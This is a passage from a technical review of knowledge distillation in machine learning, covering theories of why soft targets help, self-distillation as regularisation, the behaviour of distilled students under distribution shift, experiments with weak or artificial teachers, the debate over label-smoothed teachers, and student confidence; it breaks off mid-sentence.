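*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation of why some teachers help more than others, which the formula for the mixed target cannot explain. It argues that soft targets help when they are closer than hard labels to the true class probabilities. Two other theories treat distillation as regularisation, in models simple enough to analyse exactly. All three theories assume that the test data come from P, and attempts to extend the theory to Q have so far yielded few predictions about distilled students.

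### Hard labels as noisy draws

If 70% of a group of indistinguishable photographs show a BMW and 30% show a garbage truck, each photograph's label is like a single toss of a weighted coin.

Write $p^*(x)$ for the true class probabilities given an input $x$, and $\ell(f(x))$ for the list of losses that a model $f$ would incur under each possible label. The model's expected loss, or risk, is

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\bigl[\,p^*(x)\cdot \ell(f(x))\,\bigr]$$

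Training can only estimate the expected loss from $n$ examples. With hard labels, the estimate is the average of $q\cdot\ell(f(x))$, and with a teacher it is the average of $p^t(x)\cdot\ell(f(x))$. If the teacher's probabilities were exactly $p^*$, both estimates would be right on average, but Menon and colleagues prove that the teacher's would never have the higher variance, because it leaves out the randomness in drawing each label. The variances are equal only if, for each input, the loss is the same under every label that could occur. This is true when every input has only one possible label, so even a perfect teacher doesn't reduce the variance on such a task.

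Real teachers have errors of their own. Writing $\tilde R$ for the teacher's estimate of the risk, Menon and colleagues show that, for a bounded loss and some constant $C$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tilde R(f)-R(f))^2\bigr] \le \frac{1}{n}\mathrm{Var}\bigl[p^t(x)\cdot\ell(f(x))\bigr] + C\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}\,\|p^t(x)-p^*(x)\|\bigr)^2$$

The first term shrinks as the student gets more examples. The second, which measures the teacher's error, does not.

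A coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 shows the trade-off. A model trained on hard labels learns the observed share of heads, which has a mean squared error of $0.21/n$ after $n$ tosses. A teacher that always predicts 0.6 has a squared error of 0.01 for any $n$.

| Target | Mean squared error, 10 tosses | Mean squared error, 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.0210 | 0.0021 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.0174 | 0.0021 |
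| Half hard labels, half a teacher at 0.6 | 0.0078 | 0.0030 |
| Teacher at 0.6 alone | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Teacher at 0.7 alone | 0 | 0 |

The imperfect teacher helps with 10 tosses but hurts with 100. Label smoothing also lowers the variance but adds a bias towards 0.5, and with 10 tosses it helps much less than the teacher. This fits the comparison in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, where label smoothing matched distillation on full training sets but not on partial ones.

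Menon and colleagues tested whether the quality of a teacher's probabilities matters apart from its accuracy. On synthetic data with known $p^*$, they built teachers that were equally accurate but gave probabilities that were too extreme or too close to even. Students did best with the undistorted probabilities. On CIFAR-100, they distilled teachers of 8 to 56 layers into an 8-layer student. The deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their test loss and calibration error rose, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. The growing size gap between teacher and student could also explain that result, though the general trend held for 14- and 20-layer students.

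Even on ordinary data, the bound is only an upper bound, and a loose one would not rank teachers correctly. It also assumes that the teacher and student learn from separate samples, while most experiments use the same training set for both. A teacher that has memorised the hard labels will return them almost unchanged, so its low error on those examples does not predict its error on other data.

### What each method converges to

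With unlimited data and a student flexible enough to fit any probabilities, the best prediction for each input is the average of its training targets. The two methods then lead to

$$\text{label smoothing: } (1-\alpha)\,p^*(x)+\alpha u \qquad\quad \text{distillation at } \tau=1:\ (1-\alpha)\,p^*(x)+\alpha\,p^t(x)$$

Label smoothing shrinks every prediction towards uniform, and more data doesn't remove the effect. If the true probabilities are (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and α = 0.1, the student predicts (0.66, 0.26, 0.08). Smoothing doesn't change the order of the classes, so any gain in accuracy must come from the limits of the data, the model or the training procedure.

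A teacher with $p^t = p^*$ adds no such bias, even in standard distillation at a higher temperature, because both parts of the loss are smallest when the student's probabilities equal $p^*$. Softening only the teacher's probabilities brings the bias back. With τ = 4 and α = 0.5, the student's probabilities in the same example converge to (0.57, 0.29, 0.14).

Perfect calibration is a weaker condition than $p^t = p^*$. Suppose the true probability of "BMW" is 0.9 for one group of photographs and 0.5 for another, equally common group. A teacher that gives 0.7 to both is perfectly calibrated. With α = 0.5, its student learns 0.8 for the first group and 0.6 for the second. The student's average is still 0.7, so its predictions don't shift towards uniform overall, but it is underconfident on the first group and overconfident on the second. If the test data came only from the second group, both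 teacher and student would be overconfident, even though the teacher was perfectly calibrated on P.

### Repeated self-distillation in a kernel model

When the teacher and student in self-distillation share the same architecture and training data, a gain cannot come from extra data. In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) explain the gain as stronger regularisation. They study kernel regression, choosing the smoothest function whose mean squared error on the training data is at most a tolerance ε. After the first round, each round uses only the previous model's predictions as targets.

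The solution is a weighted sum of basis functions, which depend on the training inputs and on what counts as smooth. Each basis function has a positive number $d_k$, its eigenvalue, which is roughly larger for smoother functions. Fitting the model multiplies the part of the labels that lies along basis function $k$ by $d_k/(d_k+c)$, where $c$ is a positive number that depends on the tolerance. After the first fit and $t$ rounds of self-distillation, the total factor is

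$$\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{d_k}{d_k+c_i}$$

If $c$ is held at 0.1 for simplicity, the first fit keeps 91% of the component along a basis function with eigenvalue 1 and 50% of the component along one with eigenvalue 0.1. After three rounds of self-distillation, 68% of the first component remains but only 6% of the second. In the full analysis $c$ changes from round to round, and Mobahi and colleagues prove that the ratio between two such factors has a lower bound that grows with each round. The model thus relies on fewer and fewer basis functions. Eventually the targets become so small that the zero function meets the tolerance, and the solution collapses.

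Stopping training early, in the sense of accepting a larger error, raises $c$ once. In the example, this can never make the first factor more than 10 times the second, whereas three rounds of self-distillation make it 11 times the second. Further rounds increase the ratio without limit until the collapse.

Mobahi and colleagues ran more than ten rounds of self-distillation on neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the training labels fell over the rounds, while test accuracy rose and then fell, as the theory suggests. The theory covers only squared error, but cross-entropy training gave a similar pattern.

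Label smoothing changes every target in the same way, regardless of the other training examples, whereas self-distillation weakens the patterns that are hard for the model to express. Self-distillation has this effect only if the teacher does not fit its labels perfectly. With ε = 0, the teacher's predictions equal the labels, so another round changes nothing.

The theorem does not ensure that the surviving patterns hold under Q. In Colored MNIST, if colour corresponded to the eigenvalue of 1 and shape to 0.1, self-distillation would make the student depend more on colour, and its accuracy would probably fall when the correlation between colour and label reversed at test time. Self-distillation would help if shape had the larger eigenvalue.

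### A solvable model with a smaller student

*Solvable Model for Inheriting the Regularization through Knowledge Distillation* (Saglietti and Zdeborová, 2020) studies a student weaker than its teacher. Both are linear classifiers, but the student can use only half of the input dimensions. The data form two overlapping Gaussian clusters, one for each class, with 20% of the examples in the smaller cluster. A method from statistical physics gives a set of equations for the test error in the limit where the numbers of dimensions and examples grow in a fixed ratio. The method is not fully rigorous, but simulations with 4,000 dimensions agreed with it closely in most settings.

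In one comparison, the teacher was trained with a penalty on large weights, while the student was trained without one, using only the teacher's outputs. The student still benefited from the teacher's regularisation. With 4.5 examples per dimension, it did almost exactly as well as a student trained on hard labels with the penalty applied directly. With 1.5, the direct penalty worked better. Tuning the mix of hard labels and teacher outputs could match the best direct penalty but not beat it.

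The same held when smoothed labels replaced the penalty. A student distilled from a teacher trained on smoothed labels had the same test error as a student trained on them directly. Within this model, then, regularising the teacher is just an indirect way to regularise the student.

The result changed when Saglietti and Zdeborová distilled from a better teacher, one with the lowest test error that any method could achieve on this problem. Its student beat the best direct penalty and came close to the lowest error possible for a classifier with half the dimensions. The student gained from the teacher's knowledge, which no choice of penalty could supply. However, some of the gain may have come from extra data. To keep the calculation tractable, they gave this teacher random errors unrelated to the student's training examples, as if it had learned from a separate sample of the same size.

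The best teacher for P can also be a poor one for Q. To minimise errors on P, the teacher favours the larger class in doubtful cases. With unlimited data, Saglietti and Zdeborová's error formula gives such a classifier an error of 11% on P. If the class proportions reversed at test time, its error would be 31%, compared with 16% for a classifier that treated the classes equally. A student that copied the optimal teacher exactly would also favour the larger class.

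### What changes under Q

Each of these results averages over inputs from P. For Menon and colleagues, a good teacher has a small average error on P, which leaves its error on Q open. Even under covariate shift, the case most favourable to distillation because $p^*(x)$ stays the same, the relevant inequality is

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(\text{student}) \le \mathrm{err}_Q(\text{teacher}) + \Pr_{x\sim Q}[\text{student and teacher disagree}]$$

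which contains neither the teacher's error on P nor the student's.

Agreement on P limits disagreement on Q only if the two distributions overlap. If no input is more than $B$ times as likely under Q as under P, the rate of disagreement on Q is at most $B$ times the rate on P. Suppose a group of images makes up 1% of P and 50% of Q, so that $B$ is 50, and the two models disagree on half of that group and nowhere else. Then they disagree on 0.5% of P and 25% of Q.

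In the background section's example of correlation shift, colours match labels 90% of the time in training and 10% at test time. Every combination of shape and colour still occurs in training, and $B$ is 9. In a pure diversity shift, such as from photographs to cartoons, no finite $B$ exists, and agreement on P alone guarantees nothing about Q.

A guarantee then has to come from the form of the models. A linear student can recover a linear teacher from enough examples, but most students are too small to match their teachers on every input. Suppose the teacher's logit is $x^2$ and the student can only fit a straight line. On training inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the least-squares fit is $x - 1/6$, which is never off by more than 1/6. At $x = 3$, the teacher's logit is 9 and the student's is about 2.8. Neither more data from the same range nor a better teacher would help.

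Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, separate these problems formally. They split the difference between a student's test risk and its distillation loss in training into two parts:

$$R_Q(f) - \hat R^{D}_P(f) = \underbrace{R_P(f) - \hat R^{D}_P(f)}_{\text{quality of the teacher on } P} + \underbrace{R_Q(f) - R_P(f)}_{\text{change of distribution}}$$

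Here $\hat R^{D}_P$ is the training loss against the teacher's outputs. Theories like that of Menon and colleagues address only the first part.

Popp and colleagues also found evidence that the second part can be large. They distilled CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of images and captions, using bird photographs in which water birds always appeared over water and land birds over land. Half of the test images reversed this pairing, and those images accounted for 94% of the 828 disagreements between teacher and student. In a similar experiment with faces, 96% of 2,351 disagreements were on groups missing from the training data. The teacher was accurate on both test sets, so its errors cannot explain most of the disagreement.

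### Attempts at a theory for shifted data

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, bound the risk on shifted data by the risk on the original data plus a distance:

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + w(Q,P)$$

The distance $w$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The result assumes that the shift leaves the correct labels unchanged and that both distributions have smooth densities. A second version adds a term for the limited size of the training set.

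The teacher does not appear in this bound, which applies equally to a model trained on hard labels. Suppose the distance between photographs and sketches is 0.5, and a student and its undistilled baseline both have a risk of 0.2 on photographs. The bound then allows each a risk of up to 0.7 on sketches, so it can't be used to predict which will do better.

Zhou and colleagues generate additional training images by perturbing photographs to raise the teacher's loss. If these images bring the training distribution closer to Q, the bound becomes tighter. They argue that a teacher trained on more diverse data will produce more useful images, and support this by bounding the absolute difference between the distances to Q achieved with two teachers. Because the difference is absolute, the result allows the teacher trained on more diverse data to have a larger effect but does not show that the effect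 is an improvement. The students they distilled from CLIP did become more robust, but this did not follow from the bound.

Popp and colleagues prove a more specific result about generated images. They assume that the teacher is accurate on the training, test and generated images, and that the generated images are harder for the student than for the teacher. Under these assumptions, adding a suitable share of generated images to the training set narrows the gap between the student's training and test risk. But the proposition holds the student fixed. For example, a student might have a risk of 0.2 on the training images, 1.4 on the generated ones and 1.0 on the test set. Its risk on an equal mixture of training and generated images is 0.8, so the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2 while the test risk stays at 1.0. Retraining on the mixture may well lower the test risk, but the proof does not show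 that it does.

The ShiftKD benchmark describes the shift itself. Zhang and colleagues associate diversity shift with a change in the distribution of inputs, and correlation shift with a change in the distribution of labels given inputs. Information theory offers an exact version of this division. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one variable reveals about another. If $E$ records whether an example comes from the training or the test data, then

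$$I(E;X,Y) = I(E;X) + I(E;Y\mid X)$$

The first term on the right measures the change in the inputs, and the second measures the change in the labels given the inputs. The identity holds for any pair of data sets without assumptions about either model, so it can't be used to predict the effects of distillation. It also doesn't reliably separate the two kinds of shift. If a digit's shape fully determines its label, reversing the colours changes only the distribution of images, so the second term is zero even though reversing the colours is the standard example of correlation shift.

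Menon and colleagues suggest a more practical use of the teacher, though they report no experiment. One way to prepare for covariate shift is to minimise the average loss over the inputs with the highest expected loss, say the top 10%. A single hard label gives a poor estimate of an input's expected loss, while the teacher's probabilities give an estimate directly, with some bias. The method would protect against test data that overrepresent difficult inputs from P, but not against inputs that P lacks.

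*Iterative Calibration and Learning* (2026) bounds a distilled language model's error on a target set of questions when feedback is available only for a source set. The bound requires, roughly, that the right behaviour on both sets lies within the same class of models and that the source questions are enough to identify it. These conditions make explicit the link between P and Q that the earlier theories lack, but they would be hard to verify for a real student model. The paper also cites results for ordinary prediction under covariate shift, where the difficulty depends on how much information the source data contain about the parameters that matter for the target, even without a limit on $B$. Those results assume that the model can represent the truth.

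*TILT* (2026) used a weak student on CIFAR-100 so that covariate shift would have a visible effect, and changed the brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness of the test images. It compared hard-label training and plain distillation with versions of distillation that add a term for the shifted data. Even with a small amount of corruption, the modified versions outperformed both baselines, so an accurate teacher and softened outputs alone did not protect the student as well.

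## Experiments that replace the teacher

If soft targets only regularise the student, an inaccurate teacher should work nearly as well as an accurate one. Researchers have tested this by replacing the usual teacher with a smaller network, a barely trained one, an earlier copy of the student or a fixed formula. These experiments all used ordinary test splits, so their results apply to accuracy on the training distribution P, and robustness on the shifted distribution Q remains untested.

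### Small, barely trained and artificial teachers

Yuan and colleagues first reversed the usual roles by having small networks teach larger ones on CIFAR-100. MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, reached only 68.38% accuracy when it learned from hard labels, but its soft targets raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 75.87% to 77.28%. The more accurate network improved in all eight pairs they tried on this data set, by 0.50 to 1.48 percentage points.

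They then tried teachers that had hardly learned the task. One, a ResNet-18 trained for a single pass through the data instead of the usual 200, classified only 15.48% of test images correctly. Distilling from it raised MobileNetV2's accuracy by 2.27 points, compared with 2.67 from the fully trained version.

The last replacement was the artificial teacher, or virtual teacher, from the comparison of loss functions, which assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct class. The table compares these sources of soft targets for MobileNetV2.

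| Source of soft targets | Accuracy of the source | Accuracy of MobileNetV2 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (hard labels) | – | 68.38% | – |
| Label smoothing | – | 69.32% | 0.94 |
| ResNet-18, 1 pass | 15.48% | 70.65% | 2.27 |
| Virtual teacher | 100% by design | 70.88% | 2.50 |
| Earlier copy of MobileNetV2 | 68.38% | 70.96% | 2.58 |
| ResNet-18, fully trained | 75.87% | 71.05% | 2.67 |
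| ResNet-50, 50 passes | 45.82% | 71.45% | 3.07 |
| ResNet-50, fully trained | 78.16% | 71.04% | 2.66 |
| ResNeXt-29, 50 passes | 51.94% | 71.52% | 3.14 |
| ResNeXt-29, fully trained | 81.03% | 71.65% | 3.27 |

The teacher's accuracy mattered surprisingly little. The half-trained ResNet-50 was even a slightly better teacher than the fully trained one. Full training had a clearer advantage with other teacher-student pairs. ResNet-18 gained 1.41 points from the half-trained ResNeXt-29 and 1.97 from the fully trained one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with smaller images, the compact network ShuffleNetV2 gained 0.15 points from a ResNet-18 with 9.41% accuracy and 0.68 from the fully trained version.

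A low-accuracy teacher's outputs can still contain information about which classes resemble each other. Random guessing on CIFAR-100 gives 1% accuracy, so a network at 15.48% has learned something, and it may well confuse a maple with an oak more often than with a bus. Using barely trained teachers therefore separates the effect of teacher accuracy from that of soft targets, but it doesn't show whether the soft targets help by conveying class similarity or by regularising the student.

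The virtual teacher treats all wrong classes alike and gives every photograph of a class the same target, so its 2.50-point gain must come from regularisation. On ImageNet it improved four networks by 0.34 to 0.65 points. Yuan and colleagues report one ImageNet comparison with a real teacher, in which a DenseNet-121 teacher improved ResNet-18 by 0.56 points and the virtual teacher improved it by 0.40.

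With MobileNetV2 as the student, ordinary label smoothing gave only about a third of the gain from a fully trained ResNet-18 teacher, but with ResNet-18 as the student, it did as well as a real teacher (1.39 points against 1.32). The results are therefore better evidence that distillation regularises than that it is equivalent to label smoothing.

Yuan and colleagues chose α and τ by a grid search over shorter training runs, while the undistilled baseline has no such settings to tune. If a teacher is bad, the search can reduce its weight until it does little harm. The gap between good and bad teachers could therefore be small after tuning even if it is large at fixed settings.

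Sultan suggests that weak teachers may also succeed because a student with limited training data can fail to imitate a much larger teacher, in which case the teacher's extra accuracy doesn't help. Sultan trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, on four text classification tasks, with either another DistilBERT or the larger BERT as the teacher. The DistilBERT teacher produced the more accurate student on three of the tasks, by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

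These differences come from single runs, and when Sultan tuned the temperature as well, the smaller teacher was ahead on only two tasks. The explanation can account for Yuan and colleagues' finding that a strong teacher is hardly better than a weak one, but not for the gain they got from a virtual teacher that has no information about the images. Label smoothing also did worse in Sultan's experiments than in theirs. At τ = 1, DistilBERT was less accurate with label smoothing than with hard labels on three of the four tasks, while both kinds of distillation improved on hard labels on all four.

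### Varied confidence across examples

Zhang and Sabuncu repeated self-distillation for ten generations, using each student as the teacher for the next. They trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, set τ to 1 and used hard labels only for the first model. Test accuracy generally rose over the generations.

Two properties of the teachers' outputs on the training set rose as well. One was the average predictive entropy. The other, which Zhang and Sabuncu call confidence diversity, is the variation between examples in the probability of the correct class. If $C$ is that probability for a randomly chosen training example and $p_C$ is its density, confidence diversity is

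$$h(C) = -\int p_C(c)\,\log p_C(c)\,dc$$

Suppose one teacher assigns the correct class a probability of 0.85 on each of three photographs, and another assigns it 0.99, 0.90 and 0.66. The average is the same, but only the second teacher's probabilities distinguish typical photographs from ambiguous ones.

Since entropy and diversity rose together, Zhang and Sabuncu also softened a single teacher's outputs at a range of temperatures τ. Average entropy kept rising with τ, but confidence diversity and the students' accuracy both levelled off at about τ = 2.5. The best of these students gained far more than any of the ten generations had, so repeated self-distillation seems to be a slow way to soften a teacher.

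The fact that both curves flatten at the same temperature is only suggestive evidence, because temperature also changes how the teacher divides probability among the wrong classes. But the finding fits the kernel theory of Mobahi and colleagues, in which repeated rounds of distillation suppress patterns the model finds hard to express. A model that can no longer fit unusual examples will probably be less confident about them than about typical ones.

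A second set of experiments controlled the average amount of smoothing. Zhang and Sabuncu adjusted label smoothing and self-distillation so that both gave the correct class an average target of about 0.85. They compared the two methods on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species), with two architectures and five runs each. Self-distillation was more accurate in all six cases. The same pattern held for average targets of 0.9 and 0.7.

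To find out how much of this advantage came from varied confidence, they invented Beta smoothing. It needs no separate teacher and works as follows for each small batch of training examples:

1. A running average of the model ranks the examples by how confident it is about them.
2. The method draws one random number per example from a Beta distribution, which produces values between 0 and 1.
3. The most confidently classified example gets the largest number as the soft probability of its correct class, the next gets the second largest, and so on. The wrong classes share the rest equally.
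4. The training target mixes this soft label with the hard label.

For example, with a weight of 0.4 on the hard label, draws of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50 give the correct classes targets of 0.97, 0.91, 0.82 and 0.70. Their average is 0.85, as in label smoothing.

Beta smoothing beat label smoothing in five of the six cases and roughly matched self-distillation on the bird photographs. Beta smoothing treats all wrong classes alike, so these gains can't come from class similarity. When Zhang and Sabuncu assigned the random numbers to examples without regard to the ranking, most of the benefit disappeared, so variation seems to help only if the ambiguous examples get the softer targets.

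This is still regularisation, but it requires some knowledge of the examples. In self-distillation the teacher supplies that knowledge, and a better teacher appears to supply more. Zhang and Sabuncu swapped the ResNet and DenseNet teachers while keeping the entropy and diversity of the targets the same. ResNet students improved with the more accurate DenseNet teacher, and DenseNet students got worse with the ResNet teacher. Teacher quality therefore mattered when the amount of smoothing was fixed, whereas Yuan and colleagues had allowed that amount to vary in their search.

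Two other experiments in the same paper support the regularisation account. A student gained less from the same teacher as Zhang and Sabuncu increased weight decay, a standard regulariser that penalises large weights. The relative gain also shrank as they added training data, but this is weaker evidence because Menon and colleagues' theory, in which the teacher reduces the noise of hard labels, predicts it too.

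### The dispute over smoothed teachers

Another way to test the value of wrong-class probabilities is to remove information from them. Training the teacher on smoothed labels does this to some extent, because those labels give every wrong class the same probability.

Müller and colleagues found that teachers trained with label smoothing produce worse students. On MNIST, a teacher trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. With label smoothing in place of dropout, the teacher's error fell to 0.59% but the student's rose to 0.91%. Because the smoothed teacher also lacked dropout, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label smoothing.

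Their experiment on CIFAR-10, a 10-class relative of CIFAR-100, is better controlled. They measured the softness of each set of targets by the probability that it gave to wrong classes on the training data:

$$\gamma = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\frac{K}{K-1}\sum_k (1-q_k)\,p^t_{\tau,k}\Bigr]$$

For label smoothing, γ equals α. AlexNet students were trained on the outputs of a 56-layer ResNet, a much more complex network, without any hard labels. When the teacher had learned from hard labels and a temperature softened its outputs, every student was more accurate than the students trained directly with label smoothing. When the teacher's outputs were soft because it had been trained with label smoothing, the students did no better than with direct label smoothing, and sometimes worse. The same amount of softness therefore had different effects, depending on the information in the teacher's wrong-class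 probabilities.

Müller and colleagues explain this by looking at the network's second-to-last layer. With hard labels, photographs of one class form a broad cluster there, and each photograph lies at its own distance from the other classes. Label smoothing tightens the cluster, so the teacher represents different poodles almost identically. They also estimated how much information the difference between two logits gives about which of 600 training images the network has received. Late in training, and especially with label smoothing, the estimate fell towards $\log 2$, which is just enough to identify which of two classes an image belongs to.

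Shen, Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021). They distilled a ResNet-50 into students at τ = 1, again without hard labels. On ImageNet, training the teacher with label smoothing raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 student from 71.4% to 71.8% and of a ResNet-50 student from 76.3% to 77.1%. On the bird photographs, the gains were 1.3 and 1.4 points.

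On bird images, the teacher trained with label smoothing was 1.6 points more accurate than the one trained without it, which could explain its students' advantage. The two ImageNet teachers differed by less than 0.1 points, so that explanation doesn't work there. Shen and colleagues accept that smoothing erases information, but think the loss mostly concerns classes that are easy to tell apart. A classifier gains little from knowing how much a poodle resembles a fish. Tighter clusters also move similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, further apart, which helps the student distinguish them.

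They measured the erasure by how much a teacher's probabilities vary within a class. For ResNet-50, label smoothing lowered this variance only from 0.322 to 0.311. But the measure squares the differences, so large probabilities dominate it, and it poorly reflects the small wrong-class probabilities that concerned Müller and colleagues.

In *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022) took ResNet-50 teachers trained with and without label smoothing and distilled each at the same set of temperatures, applied to both teacher and student. Each table cell gives the student's accuracy in per cent, first with the hard-label teacher and then with the smoothed teacher.

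| Student and data | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 71.55 / 71.62 | 71.35 / 68.43 | 69.57 / 66.57 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.50 / 77.04 | 76.20 / 76.10 | 75.39 / 75.82 |
| ResNet-18, birds | 80.17 / 80.95 | 80.81 / 80.43 | 80.79 / 78.20 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 82.90 / 83.74 | 82.53 / 83.38 | 82.09 / 82.14 |
| MobileNetV2, birds | 81.14 / 81.73 | 81.90 / 80.61 | 81.26 / 78.96 |

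At τ = 1 the smoothed teacher was better for every student, as Shen and colleagues had found. At τ = 3 it was worse for the three small students by 2.3 to 3.0 points. This agrees with Müller and colleagues, whose MNIST experiment matched logits, which corresponds to a high temperature. The ResNet-50 students, however, still did better with the smoothed teacher in three of the four comparisons above τ = 1.

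Chandrasegaran and colleagues attribute the harm to what they call systematic diffusion. When shown a standard poodle, the smoothed teacher still gives noticeable probability to miniature and toy poodles. A higher temperature brings those probabilities closer to that of the correct breed, while the probabilities of unrelated classes remain negligible. The student then learns to place the breeds close together, which undoes the separation that Shen and colleagues observed.

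Temperature doesn't fully settle the dispute. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the smoothed teachers taught at τ = 1 and still produced worse students. But Müller and colleagues compared them with hard-label teachers at higher temperatures, which Shen and colleagues never tested. At τ = 1, a confident teacher's wrong-class probabilities are too small to matter much, so comparing teachers only at that temperature leaves out most of the information a hard-label teacher can give a student.

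On the bird photographs, raising the temperature from τ = 1 to τ = 2 improved the accuracy of the hard-label teacher's small students by 0.6 and 0.8 points and reduced that of the smoothed teacher's by 0.5 and 1.1 points. If only softness mattered, the change should have affected both teachers' students in the same way, so the wrong-class probabilities carry information that affects the student. This information has modest practical value in this table, however, since with the best temperature for each teacher, the small students' accuracies differ by less than 0.2 points, and the ResNet-50 students do better with the smoothed teacher.

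### Uniform targets in newer experiments

In the largest recent test, *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on images, sound and text. Their main control replaces the teacher with a uniform distribution and leaves the rest of the training procedure unchanged, which amounts to label smoothing. The table gives accuracies for self-distillation at τ = 1 with the first of three teachers per task, averaged over ten students. "Best α" is whichever of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 gave the highest accuracy.

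| Task | Hard labels | Real teacher, best α | Uniform target, best α | Real teacher, α = 0.9 | Uniform target, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 60.5% | 60.5% | 60.7% | 60.5% | 58.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, altered images | 64.0% | 64.4% | 65.7% | 64.2% | 40.0% |
| Spoken commands | 87.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% | 88.4% | 84.4% |
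| Urban sounds | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.8% | 79.6% | 58.5% |

With a well-chosen weight α, the uniform target beat the real teacher on every task, though often by very little. At α = 0.9, the uniform target failed badly on some tasks, while the real teacher never did. This is because a large weight on the uniform target leaves the student with little evidence of which class is correct, whereas the real teacher's outputs mostly favour the correct class.

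Some of these teachers produced soft targets that were practically hard labels at τ = 1. The ordinary Tiny-ImageNet teacher, for example, had a training loss of 0.0014, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.999 for the correct class. The version with randomly altered training images is a fairer test, because its teacher had a training loss of 0.67 and much softer outputs. The uniform target gained more than the teacher's soft targets in that version too, 1.7 points against 0.4. For self-distillation at τ = 1, this is good evidence that class similarity isn't needed for a gain in accuracy.

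*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* provides evidence against the claim that label smoothing and distillation give similar gains. On the full CIFAR-100 training set, label smoothing added 0.47 points of accuracy and distillation added 2.12. With a tenth of the data, hard labels gave 35.4% accuracy, label smoothing added 0.4 points and distillation added 25.5. The teacher had been trained on the full training set, so most of that last gain probably comes from the teacher's extra data.

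The same paper also replaced the teacher's probabilities with its most likely class. The gain shrank, especially on small training sets. Much of the additional knowledge must therefore reach the student through the probabilities the teacher assigns to wrong classes.

Temperature may explain why the two papers' results differ on full training sets. Mason-Williams and colleagues kept τ at 1 in these experiments, where a confident teacher's outputs contain little information about the wrong classes, while *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* tuned τ for each data set. But the 1.65-point difference between its two methods on CIFAR-100 may not be due to class similarity, because Yuan and colleagues' virtual teacher also beat label smoothing by about 1.6 points on MobileNetV2, with a high temperature and no information about class similarity. A comparison at the same high temperature, with a virtual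 teacher as the control, would be more informative.

For language models, whether the teacher can be replaced seems to depend on how easily the student overfits. *Label Smoothing in Disguise?* (2026) studied small models trained to generate Bangla text from limited data, with teachers trained on the same data. A single label smoothing constant reproduced most of the benefit of distillation. Hard-label training did as well as any form of distillation if it stopped before the model overfitted. Teacher quality barely affected the student, although this finding comes from one task and one run.

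The evidence against label smoothing in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* comes from pretraining, where models usually see far more text and protection against overfitting probably helps less. A regulariser could therefore replace the teacher in the Bangla experiments but not in pretraining, so the two results need not conflict.

None of these comparisons used shifted test data, even when such data were easy to obtain. MNLI, one of Sultan's four tasks, comes with an evaluation set from genres absent from training, but Sultan used only the set that matches the training genres. A virtual teacher that does as well as a real one on P might do worse on Q because it can't pass on a real teacher's knowledge of unusual inputs, or better because it can't pass on a real teacher's reliance on misleading cues, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them.

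## Are distilled students less overconfident?

A distilled student is usually about as confident as its teacher. Whether it is less overconfident than an undistilled baseline depends on how confident the teacher is and how much of the teacher's accuracy the student acquires. Label smoothing lowers confidence more predictably, but sometimes by far too much. Most measurements come from ordinary test data, and the few from shifted data are less encouraging.

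### Entropy in text classifiers

Sultan argued that distillation can raise or lower a student's entropy, and tested this by training DistilBERT classifiers in several ways. On SST-2, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, average entropy was 0.110 with hard labels, 0.445 with label smoothing, 0.059 after distillation from the larger BERT, and 0.098 after self-distillation.

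When the teacher and student swapped roles, distillation instead raised the student's entropy in three of the four experiments. On SST-2, BERT had an entropy of 0.012 when trained on hard labels and 0.095 when trained with DistilBERT as its teacher, close to DistilBERT's own 0.110. Sultan concludes that students acquire their teacher's confidence along with its knowledge.

The direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size, because each figure comes from a single random seed and the training schedule matters a lot. When Sultan repeated the hyperparameter search, the new SST-2 student had the same temperature and accuracy as before and nearly the same α, but its entropy was 0.011 instead of 0.059. It had trained for nine epochs instead of two, at a lower learning rate.

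The label smoothing figures mostly reflect the chosen α. On SST-2 the search selected α = 0.3, which gives targets of 0.85 and 0.15. These targets have an entropy of 0.42, and the trained model's entropy was 0.445. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, one search selected α = 0.8 and the other α = 0.13. The resulting models had almost the same accuracy, but their entropies were 0.675 and 0.295.

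Sultan did not report calibration error. Lower entropy need not mean more overconfidence, since the distilled students were also more accurate. With two classes, however, entropy puts limits on average confidence. Let $h(c)$ be the entropy of a prediction with confidence $c$, which falls from $\log 2$ at $c = 0.5$ to zero at $c = 1$. If the average entropy is $\bar H$, the average confidence $\bar c$ satisfies

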